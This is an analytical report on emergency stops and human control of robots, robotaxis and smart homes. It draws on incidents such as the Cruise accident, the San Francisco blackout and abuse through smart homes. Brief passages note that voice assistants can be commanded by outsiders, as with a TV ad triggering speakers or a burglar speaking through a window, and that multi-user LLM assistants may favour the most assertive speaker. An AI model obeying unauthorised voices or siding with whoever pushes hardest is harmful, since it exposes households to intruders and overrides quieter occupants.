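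The manual also warns that repeated unnecessary use of the button can add risk, because the robot loses controlled stability. False stops are therefore a more serious problem for walking robots than for wheeled ones, which they mostly just delay.

### Getting down before the power goes off

Robots could do better than collapse or freeze. Prather and Keller's report includes a scale for how a robot behaves after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The scale is an example for future standards committees to consider, and no manufacturer has to follow it.

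| Level | What the robot does | Likely effect on someone beside a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | The robot may collapse on them |
| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb its motion | It may still topple |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | It takes up less space but could curl up against them |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | It can avoid them if its sensors and software still work |
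| 4 | Always moves so that losing power would not endanger anyone | They are protected before anyone presses the button |

Level 4 would suit bystanders best because it doesn't depend on anything working after someone presses stop. Prather and Keller suggest that when people are near, a humanoid could keep both feet on the ground and hold a pose that would make it fall away from them. In a crowded restaurant, though, there may be people on every side, so crouching is more useful. By the formula above, a robot that crouched to half its height would hit the floor at about 18 km/h instead of 25, with half the energy.

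Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new danger because Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility next added an onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until Digit can stop gently without falling. Agility still did not consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, and kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

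In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the robot is already kneeling when someone can reach its stop button, it is much less likely to hurt them by falling.

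This is promising, but the evidence comes mainly from the manufacturer. Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of what happens when a stranger stops one. Neither Agility nor Claims Journal reports how often Digit gets down without falling, or what happens if somebody pushes it on the way down. Claims Journal also reports that humanoids with legs are still less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels, and a bigger safety risk.

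Researchers have also steered a fall: in 2014 Ambarish Goswami and colleagues changed the direction in which a Nao robot fell by making it step as it lost its balance. The step moves the edge of the foot over which the robot tips. Stepping requires working motors, so an emergency stop that cut power immediately would prevent it. Nao is knee-high and weighs about 5 kg, so the method may not work as well on a humanoid weighing 66 kg.

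The drawback of a controlled stop is that the robot keeps moving while it gets down. If its arm is hitting someone, the arm should stop at once while the legs keep balancing. But some robots swing their arms to balance, and Prather and Keller warn that such recovery movements can create new hazards. Designers could limit the force of the arms during the descent. They would also need a fallback for when the balancing software has failed, such as damping the joints if the robot has not got down within a second or two.

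There is not yet an agreed way to test whether a robot can do this reliably. Engineers usually rate safety equipment by the probability that it fails dangerously in an hour of operation. Prather and Keller argue that this is a poor measure of balance, because balance depends on the floor, the load and any push the robot receives. They consider the share of attempts that succeed more informative, and propose a test in which someone deliberately destabilises the robot and measures its recovery and the force of any impact.

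A success rate would also show how much false stops matter. Suppose people press a humanoid's button once every 20 working hours, as in the earlier illustration, and one controlled stop in 100 ends in a fall. The button will cause a fall about once every 2,000 working hours, usually with somebody standing next to the robot. A company could reduce these falls by discouraging needless presses or by improving the descent, and a better descent would also help in real emergencies.

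### The coming standard leaves out public places

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026 the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft, several stages from publication. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version begun in January 2026.

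The draft applies only to industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access". It would cover a humanoid in a factory but not one dancing in a restaurant. For robots elsewhere, the draft refers to other standards such as ISO 13482. But as Prather and Keller note, the existing ISO 13482 simply tells designers to minimise instability such as overturning, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Unless the revision of ISO 13482 covers balancing robots in more detail, the rules will be least specific for the humanoids that bystanders are most likely to meet.

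Existing limits on how hard a robot may touch a person don't fill this gap either. Prather and Keller explain that the limits for collaborative robots assume a single arm and a worker who is deliberately sharing a task with it. The limits generally don't cover random contact with bystanders, and nobody knows what the equivalent limits for a humanoid should be. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found growing interest in controlling falls and hardware failures, but a lag in adapting safety standards.

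Manufacturers will probably borrow from ISO 25785-1 when they build robots for the public, but they should be careful with any part that relies on training. A factory can teach its workers to step back after pressing the stop button, but a robot in a restaurant has to be safe for someone who doesn't.

### When nobody can tell why a machine has stopped

A car that loses power stays upright, but stopping can still create danger because people nearby have to guess what the car will do next. In 2023 Barry Brown and others called this the "halting problem" in an analysis of social media videos of self-driving cars in traffic. The cars often stopped for no visible reason, so other road users could not tell whether the cars were giving way. Some appeared to wait for another car and then set off just as it did, which left both stuck.

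Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, found the same problem at a large European airport, where they filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours. In one scene a robot stopped directly in front of two pairs of travellers, although it could have passed before they reached it. The travellers stopped too, waited a few seconds and walked round it. The robot then started again and turned towards a mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past.

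In another scene, a robot drove towards a gap in a café queue. The people moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled. One of them widened the gap. After a few more seconds, the robot turned away and went round the queue, forcing somebody else to step aside.

The robots did not hit anyone in these scenes. Brown and colleagues chose clips that illustrated difficulties, so the recordings don't show how often such confusion occurs. A slow cleaning robot also gives people much more time to recover from a wrong guess than a driver has when steering round a stationary robotaxi just as it pulls away.

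The mother at the airport had to hurry her child along because the robot started again without warning. An emergency stop would avoid this, because the machine stays still until someone resets it. But people who arrive later will not know that anyone pressed a button, and may wait for the machine to move or step in front of it at the wrong moment. A stopped machine should show that it will not move, with a signal that distinguishes this from an ordinary pause, and give a clear warning before it starts again.

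### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

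California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because a car left in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or hold up an ambulance. But it is dangerous if someone is under the car. The software did not recognise that anyone was, though a person on the pavement could have seen them at once.

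A stop button on the outside of the car would probably not have saved her, because the car moved off again too soon for anyone to reach it. That danger needs an automatic response, which the recall was meant to provide. A button could help when there is more time, for example if a child crawls under a parked robotaxi or a door closes on a passenger's coat.

When someone is caught under a car, a bystander who presses a stop button wants the car to stay still. Waymo's passengers have a button that makes the car pull over, which is useful when they want to get out. If a company wired an outside button to the same routine, a bystander trying to help could make the car move and badly injure the person underneath. An outside button should hold the car where it is, and the two buttons should have different labels.

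Keeping the car still can also be wrong, for example when it is on a level crossing or blocking a fire engine. Firefighters, or an operator who can see all around and under the car, would then need a way to let it move again. But passers-by are unlikely to cause a sudden halt in fast traffic, because they can reach the button only when the car is stationary or barely moving.

### Is this a reason to keep the stop from bystanders?

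A robot that falls when a stranger stops it will also fall when an employee does. The three employees at Haidilao were holding the robot when it froze, and if it had gone limp, they would have had to carry its weight or let it drop. Training does help, because a trained operator can step back and use a remote control, or wait until the robot has both feet on the ground. This is a good reason to give staff extra controls, such as the power cut in Rainbow Robotics' app, and to keep those controls away from the public.

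The risk of a fall is a weaker reason to give bystanders no control, because a flat battery or a broken part can bring a humanoid down without anyone touching it. Without a stop button, bystanders could still be hit by a falling robot and would have no way to stop its arms. A robot that can't be stopped safely near people shouldn't be running near them. Until a manufacturer can show that its robot gets down safely, it should keep the robot behind a barrier, as Agility did with the earlier Digits.

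## Can a remote operator replace a person on the spot?

Supporters of operator control can point to remote staff to answer much of the case for a public stop button. If a trained operator is already watching a robot through its cameras, a bystander may not need to intervene. This depends on how soon the operator notices a problem and what they can make the robot do about it.

### What remote staff see and do

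Remote operators can be drivers or assistants. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant only gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and the car's software still does the driving. For example, an assistant might confirm that a car may cross a junction but would not steer it across.

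Robotaxi companies mostly use remote assistants, who step in when the software cannot proceed or has low confidence in how to proceed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on seven American companies' answers to questions the senator sent in February 2026. The assistants generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, although Tesla's may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants step in.

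A draft rule from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) lists camera feeds and the car's speed as examples of what companies share with remote assistants. An assistant who can see the road can still give bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Anyone at the roadside could have seen the sign but had no way to correct the assistant.

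The connection also takes time. The average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. If the reply takes as long to travel as the picture, an overseas assistant's answer arrives at least half a second after the event, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved about 7 metres. This delay matters a great deal for remote driving but hardly at all for a car already waiting at a junction, where the assistant needs far longer to understand the scene.

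Several companies' driverless cars are supposed to pull over and stop without help if the connection fails. California also requires a backup communications network for driverless cars. But pulling over can be the wrong response, as the Cruise accident showed, and no remote operator can correct it once the link is down. The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter with autonomous mobile machines and bars them from running while remote supervision is inactive. A stop button on the machine would still work during an outage if it did not depend on the same connection.

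### How many machines can one person watch?

The best figures come from delivery robots. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Baemin robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention after two years of commercial service. The operator, Woowa Brothers, tallied the figure, and The Korea Times reported it. Rojas does not break down the other 0.8%, so it is unclear how much of it was steering round an obstacle and how much was rescuing a stuck robot. Delivery robots in general tend to need intervention most often at crossings, in construction zones and around sudden obstacles.

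Measuring by distance can overstate how well the robots manage alone. A robot that waits ten minutes at a kerb for help adds nothing to the distance, although a wheelchair user may be waiting behind it. A robot that crosses on a red light unnoticed counts as having travelled without intervention. The 99.2% therefore reflects how little help the robots received, which may be less than they needed.

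One operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, while interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of the earlier rate. If each robot makes about as many deliveries as before, an operator intervenes roughly as often as in the early days. An operator with 20 camera feeds can still respond to requests for help, but can no longer watch each robot between interventions and will probably miss one that is heading for trouble without sending a request.

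A rough estimate of how busy the operator will be is:

share of the operator's time in use = *n* × *r* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of machines, *r* is the number of requests each one sends per hour, and *t* is the time in hours each request takes. Suppose 20 robots each send one request per hour, and each request takes a minute. The operator is then busy for a third of the time, which leaves some slack for when two robots need help at once. If a snowstorm raises the rate to four requests per robot per hour, the operator will have more work than one person can do, and robots will have to queue. Companies save money by having each operator supervise more machines, but this works only while the machines need help at different times.

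### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer.

This worked for most of the afternoon. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

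Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says this happened at least 63 times.

Emergency crews had a hotline to Waymo for such cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, records 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls averaged about five minutes, though one took 53, and dispatchers spent most of the total 2 hours and 36 minutes on hold.

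An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Elsewhere, a car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, though the first crew had already arrived. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) recounts that the mayor had meanwhile begun texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck.

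A power cut on this scale is rare, and Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Its staff also now receive an alert when requests suddenly rise. But the hotline had already failed in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could handle another surge.

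A public stop button would have been useless that evening, because the cars had already stopped and people needed to get them moving. This is a problem for the middle view, under which anyone may stop a machine but only the operator may restart it. If the operator takes 40 minutes, everyone behind the machine waits too. This rule is fair to bystanders only if the operator responds quickly or somebody else nearby, such as a firefighter, can also move the machine.

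Bystanders noticed the problem. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It learned of 32 from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and of another seven from calls to 911. Some of these reports had to pass through a city dispatcher and a Waymo hotline before anyone could act on them.

### How passengers and emergency crews can intervene

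A robotaxi's passengers need almost no training. They can press a button to ask the car to pull over, and they can reach Waymo's support staff through the app or a screen in the car. If the car cannot continue, Waymo tells them to stay seated with their seat belts on but lets them decide to leave. Staff also contact them when the software detects an interruption. These arrangements protect passengers who can use a screen, but not a cyclist the car has trapped against a parked lorry.

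Firefighters have more power over the car but need more steps to use it, and each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. SFMTA says they first try to direct the car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away.

California has since set time limits for some of this. The rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* implement a 2024 law and have applied since 1 July 2026 to driverless vehicles under about 4.5 tonnes. In the table, an emergency geofencing message is an electronic order to keep driverless vehicles out of a particular area.

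| What an emergency official does | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the emergency hotline | Have remote staff who know the car's situation answer | 30 seconds |
| Uses the voice link near the car | Connect the official to remote staff | 30 seconds |
| Sends an emergency geofencing message | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| Asks for a car to stop or move | Have staff who can immobilise it, move it as directed or let the official move it | None |

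The first two limits would have made a large difference in San Francisco, where the average call took ten times as long. But a prompt answer would not have fully solved the ambulance crew's problem, because a Waymo team also had to travel to the scene, and the rules set no deadline for that. The two-minute limit covers the company's order to its fleet, not the cars' departure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars inside the area must leave but doesn't say how soon.

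If a car has an override system, the system must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the car, and the manufacturer must train them to use it. None of these provisions covers a passer-by. Someone who sees a child crawl under a waiting robotaxi can shout, stand in front of it or dial 911, but has no right to an answer from the company within 30 seconds.

The new rules should also produce better records of delays. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive. A car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove on after a remote assistant's advice would not count. Over 96% of Waymo's long stops in the power cut ended with the car driving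 on.

### When the software does not request help

In the power cut, the software at least detected that it needed help. A remote assistant is much less likely to prevent harm when the software misreads a situation and carries on.

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction site incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

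The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

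It is unclear whether remote staff knew about any of these cars at the time, or how long the construction workers would have had to get out of the way. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so a worker's call to a hotline would be too late even if somebody answered within California's limit. A button on the car would not help either, because nobody could reach it at that speed. The officers on Highway 280 were trained, on the spot and had legal authority over traffic, yet the car still tried to get past them, so being nearby is of little use unless the machine responds to what people there do.

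A collision in Tallinn, Estonia, happened at a speed that might have given a bystander a better chance to intervene. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents based on press reports, dates the collision to about 6 pm on 26 October 2026. The robot went onto a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine were hurt.

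The Machine Record reports that Starship, which operates the robot, said the robot had misread the signal because of the lighting after dark, a lit-up advertising board and the way the pedestrian and traffic lights lined up. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights. If the software took the light for green, nothing would have prompted it to request help.

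Neither account shows whether a remote operator was watching, or whether any pedestrian saw the robot set off and could have stopped it. The bus company alleged that the robot left before the police came. Starship replied that the robot had ended up in a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. A remote operator may have put it there, but that is not in either account.

A robot moving at 6 km/h covers 3 metres in less than two seconds. An operator who was watching could perhaps have stopped it in that time, but an operator supervising 20 robots would probably have been watching a different one. A pedestrian waiting beside the robot could see that the light was red, and might have had a second or so to press a stop button before the robot left the kerb. Pressing it later could have stranded the robot in front of the bus. The bus driver is the only person known to have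 intervened, and the passengers fell when the driver braked.

### Comparing the delays with the harm

The table compares how long each kind of harm takes with the response times in official records and rules. Most of the times in the second column are estimates.

| Harm | Time it takes | Known remote response | Can remote staff prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot's arm hits someone | Under a second | None on record | No |
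| A delivery robot rolls into a bus's path | About two seconds | Unknown in Tallinn | Very unlikely |
| A car drives into a freeway closure | Seconds | Unknown on Route 101 | Only by keeping it away beforehand |
| A robot keeps pushing or hitting someone | Several seconds to a minute or more | California allows robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials | Only some of it |
| A stalled car delays an ambulance | Minutes | The ambulance in San Francisco arrived 40 minutes late | Yes, if they answer promptly and can move the car |

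Remote staff, like most bystanders, are too slow for the first two. A bystander has the clearest advantage when a robot keeps hurting someone. Wilkins mentions a lawsuit in which a 73-year-old woman in Arizona alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If that is right, someone a few steps away could have pressed a button to stop the later blows, while a remote operator would first have had to notice them.

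Remote control handles problems that affect many machines better. When Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the power cut, it could call back cars all over the city, which bystanders pressing buttons could not have done safely, however many there were. An order to avoid a burning street also works best when it is sent before any car has driven into it.

For problems that last minutes, bystanders need a quick way to reach remote staff. The simplest improvement would be to let anyone use the voice link that California already requires for emergency officials. A passer-by could then tell the operator directly that a car was blocking an ambulance, without waiting for a dispatcher who might be on hold. Companies would have to answer the emergency services first, because some people would call for fun and a blackout would bring many genuine calls at once.

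## Homes where only one person controls the automation

Homes rarely have a remote operator. The closest equivalent is whoever set up the app, and that person's choices affect their partner, children, guests, tenants and care workers. In *We Just Use What They Give Us* (2021), Koshy, Park and colleagues call people who add new functions to a home "pilot users" and the rest of the household "passenger users".

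The way companies organise accounts reinforces this division. Amazon tells households with Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant built on a large language model, to choose one primary account and register all shared devices under it. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, the account owner can then invite other people to create profiles and manage the home's devices. This works for a partner who lives there, but few hosts would do it for a friend staying the weekend.

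Other apps give the rest of the household less control. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 43 people with at least four smart devices each, and interviewed eight of them in 2023 and 2024. One interviewee's wife could not change a routine that the interviewee had added in the app for Tapo devices.

The person in charge is often a man. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, men configured the devices in many of the workers' own homes and decided who could use them. One participant said that a man in the family "sees himself as the head" and therefore thought he should control the cameras.

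Care workers may also know much less about the devices than their employers do. The participants in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) included nurses and a maid who were novices with smart devices, and employers who were experts. A care worker who is cold or dislikes a camera may not want to complain to the person who pays them.

### A cold guest and a nightly rule

In *I've been using Alexa for 3 months* (Tom's Guide), the reviewer asked Alexa+ to dim the lights and lower the thermostat every night at 9 pm, and it created the rule immediately. Suppose a similar rule lowers a home's heating to 16°C, and a guest who goes to bed at 10 pm is cold. The guest needs a way to override the rule, because stopping the heating would make the room even colder.

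| What the guest tries | What it requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning up the thermostat | A dial or buttons that work without a PIN | The heating comes on, but a rule may turn it down again |
| Asking the voice assistant | An assistant that accepts commands from anyone | The same |
| Using the app | An invitation from the owner | The guest can change the temperature and perhaps the rule |
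| Pulling the plug | A plug within reach | The heating stays low or goes off |

The thermostat is the guest's best option because most people have used one. On many programmable thermostats, a manual change lasts until the next scheduled change. If that is at 6:30 am, the guest has a warm night, although the rule will lower the heating again the following evening. If the owner has a second rule for 11 pm, the warmth lasts only until then. An automation that keeps checking the temperature after 9 pm and lowers it whenever it is above 17°C could reverse the guest's change within minutes.

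The guest cannot see these rules, so they may think the thermostat is broken or that the host got up and turned it down. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) points out that people in a shared home may be unable to tell whether another person, a faulty app or somebody's automation caused an unexpected change. A line on the thermostat's display, such as "lowered by the 9 pm rule", would show the cause.

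A guest may find it easier to ask the assistant for heat than to find the thermostat. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, the assistant can act on general remarks, such as a comment that a room is dark, so a guest might get more heat by telling it the bedroom is cold. But a guest who asks for the room to be warmer "at night" might accidentally create a nightly rule, and the owner could heat an empty room for weeks.

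Pulling the plug is the worst option. Many wall thermostats have no plug. Unplugging the hub that runs the automation may stop the next rule from running, but the thermostat will stay set to 16°C. Switching off the boiler leaves the whole household without heating.

Even if the guest manages to turn up the heating, a room that warms by 1°C an hour will take three hours to get from 16°C to 19°C. The German housing research institute IWU (2026) found that a third of residents in a building with automated heating thought it responded very slowly, and that residents frequently mistook the delay for a technical fault. A guest could make the same mistake and keep turning the heating up. Most of the residents found the controls easy to use, but 40% said the preset heating profiles did not match their needs.

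People often disagree about heating, and researchers have sorted these disagreements into types. *From thermal comfort to conflict* (Sovacool, Martiskainen and colleagues, 2020) draws on diaries and interviews from 100 British homes with smart heating. It describes 20 conflicts, including ones between hosts and guests, landlords and tenants, and couples. Some were minor, but in others people used the heating to accuse somebody of being lazy or wasteful. Sintov, White and Walpole collected 1,568 diary entries from 112 people and sorted their interactions over temperature into conflicts, compromises and agreements. They note that people often depart from their thermostat's program, so a guest who overrides the schedule is doing nothing unusual.

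### Whom owners would allow to use the controls

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States about 22 functions of a smart home. Each participant was asked about one function and said whether each of six kinds of people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. On average, 93.5% would always allow a spouse, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old child and 0.7% for a neighbour.

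Owners are less strict than these figures suggest, because many people who did not answer "always" chose "sometimes". Participants often wanted visitors to have control only while in the house. They were most relaxed about lights and music and most worried about functions such as deleting a door lock's records.

He and colleagues suggest from their survey that anyone at home should be able to adjust the lights, that babysitters should also be able to adjust the temperature, and that visitors should not be able to use locks, doors or cameras. The suggestion about temperature is sensible but has little direct support, since the only temperature function among the 22 was a log. The results for each function also come from only about 19 people. Everyone answered as the householder, so the survey measures what access owners would grant, which may be less than a babysitter would want.

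People may also behave differently once they live with the restrictions. Zeng and Roesner gave 19 participants in seven Seattle households an app for controlling their devices for about a month. The app could restrict a person's access altogether or allow it only when they were nearby, and people could ask for permission to use a device. Most households tried restrictions for a few days and then dropped them. They trusted each other, and being able to turn off a forgotten light from elsewhere was more useful than preventing someone from doing so.

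Only one household kept any restrictions. Its three flatmates reserved each bedroom's lights for the person who slept there, and none of them tried to control another's lights. In a different household, a woman gave her husband a child's level of access because he had caused confusion by pairing devices several times.

The people left out didn't live in the home or were less involved. One participant wanted her nanny to be able to control devices while in the house, but never added her to the app because it was too much trouble. Another avoided that trouble by letting her mother-in-law use an Amazon Echo speaker, which also bypassed the app's restrictions. Zeng and Roesner suggest giving basic control to anyone physically nearby, just as anyone in a room can use its light switch.

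These households volunteered for the study and generally got on well. Even in ordinary homes, control tends to go to the person who understands the technology. According to Zeng and Roesner's summary, *Who's In Control* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found that such people could use more of the devices' functions, knew more about what others at home were doing and could restrict other people's access.

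Open voice control can also let outsiders give commands. He et al. recall a Burger King television advertisement that made Google Home speakers read out a Wikipedia article about the Whopper, and an episode of South Park that put items in viewers' Amazon shopping carts. They also imagine a burglar telling an assistant through a slightly open window to unlock the front door. A speaker that accepts any voice is useful when a guest is cold and wants to turn up the heating, but it should not control the locks.

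### Voice assistants with several people to please

Amazon reports that tens of millions of customers use Alexa+. An assistant like this can understand a guest who has never learned its commands, but it also has to deal with people who want different things.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an assistant serving several people needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts. Training a model to serve one user does not provide such a rule, so the model may favour whoever words their request most assertively. It could follow a host who says "keep it at 16" over a guest who says they are "a bit chilly, if it's no trouble".

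*MAP* (2025) instructs a simulated care robot to serve residents in alphabetical order when their needs conflict. Everyone can understand that rule, but it always favors people whose names come early in the alphabet. In another scenario, an assistant controls the temperature for roommates who have agreed on 70°F (21°C) as normal. It must look up everyone's schedule and preferences and avoid conflicting with any of them, which is impossible if two people in the same room want different temperatures. A guest with no recorded preferences is unlikely to affect its decision.

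*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a prototype assistant for shared homes that 36 users rated 4.2 out of 5 on average. They were pleased with how it resolved conflicts. These results are encouraging, but an average rating would not show whether one person in a satisfied household always gives way.

A fixed rule is enough for heating, such as letting whoever is in a bedroom set its temperature until morning. It is easier to predict than an assistant that weighs everyone's arguments, and harder for an assertive person to talk their way around.

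### The October 2025 cloud outage

Sometimes even the owner can't control the home's automation. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the computers behind many apps, disrupted services around the world. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) dates the first signs to about 3:11 am Eastern Time. Users reported that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working. Amazon traced the problem to the system that turns web addresses into the numerical ones computers use, so the devices themselves had not broken.

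Many owners of Eight Sleep's heated, adjustable beds would have been asleep on them during the AWS outage. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds kept heating and others stayed in a sitting position. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a user whose girlfriend's side of the bed had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and would not turn down. Another user, who couldn't log in to change an alarm, felt "held hostage".

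These people had noticed the problem, wanted to act and knew that the control was on their phones, but the control did not work. 404 Media reported that one woman had to unplug her bed. Unplugging a bed is a reasonable way to stop it from overheating, but it probably would not lower one stuck upright.

The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* reports that the beds were working again by 6 pm Eastern Time, and that many customers asked for a way to control them offline. Eight Sleep soon announced an outage mode, which lets the app reach the bed over Bluetooth. This helps the owner but not a guest who doesn't have the app. A button on the side of the bed would help both by turning off the heat and lowering the frame.

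Some problems outlasted the outage. In November, Sonos' *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025) warned that Sonos speakers might have lost their connection to Alexa voice control and directed customers to reconnection instructions. If reconnecting a speaker requires the account holder's password, everyone else in the home has to wait for that person.

Smaller failures are common. In the survey by Zaidi and colleagues, 65% of participants had experienced at least one problem with a smart device. Half restarted the device to try to fix a fault, while only 12% contacted technical support. Several interviewees went back to physical controls when an app failed. Guests need a switch even more than experienced owners do when things go wrong.

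A manual switch can cause problems if the designer hasn't planned for its use. Turning off a smart bulb at an ordinary wall switch cuts its power, so it won't respond to later commands. If a guest turns off the hall light this way, a motion sensor can't turn it back on, which could leave an elderly resident in the dark. A better switch sends the bulb a command and leaves its power on.

### When an abusive partner has sole control

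Some people use a home's automation to frighten or isolate a partner. In 2018 Nellie Bowles reported on this for The New York Times after more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. Another woman's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

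The abuser often needs no technical skill. From a 2018 study with 89 survivors of abuse and professionals who work with them, Diana Freed and colleagues concluded that many abusers use the ordinary features of accounts and devices they can already access. Better protection against hackers does little to prevent this, because the system recognises the abuser as a legitimate user.

The person who controls the automation can also blame it for their own actions. Zeng and Roesner note that abusers have disguised remote harassment as automatic behaviour. Someone who turns down the heating from work can say that the schedule did it, and a partner without access to the app can't check. A record of who or what made each change would help, but an abuser could also use it to monitor when their partner was at home and what they did there.

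A dial on the wall gives the victim some control, but only if the change lasts. A thermostat could give a change made by hand priority over remote commands for, say, eight hours, except in an emergency, such as when pipes might freeze. A guest could then waste heat all night while the owner is on holiday, but protecting someone from an abuser who keeps turning the heating off matters much more.

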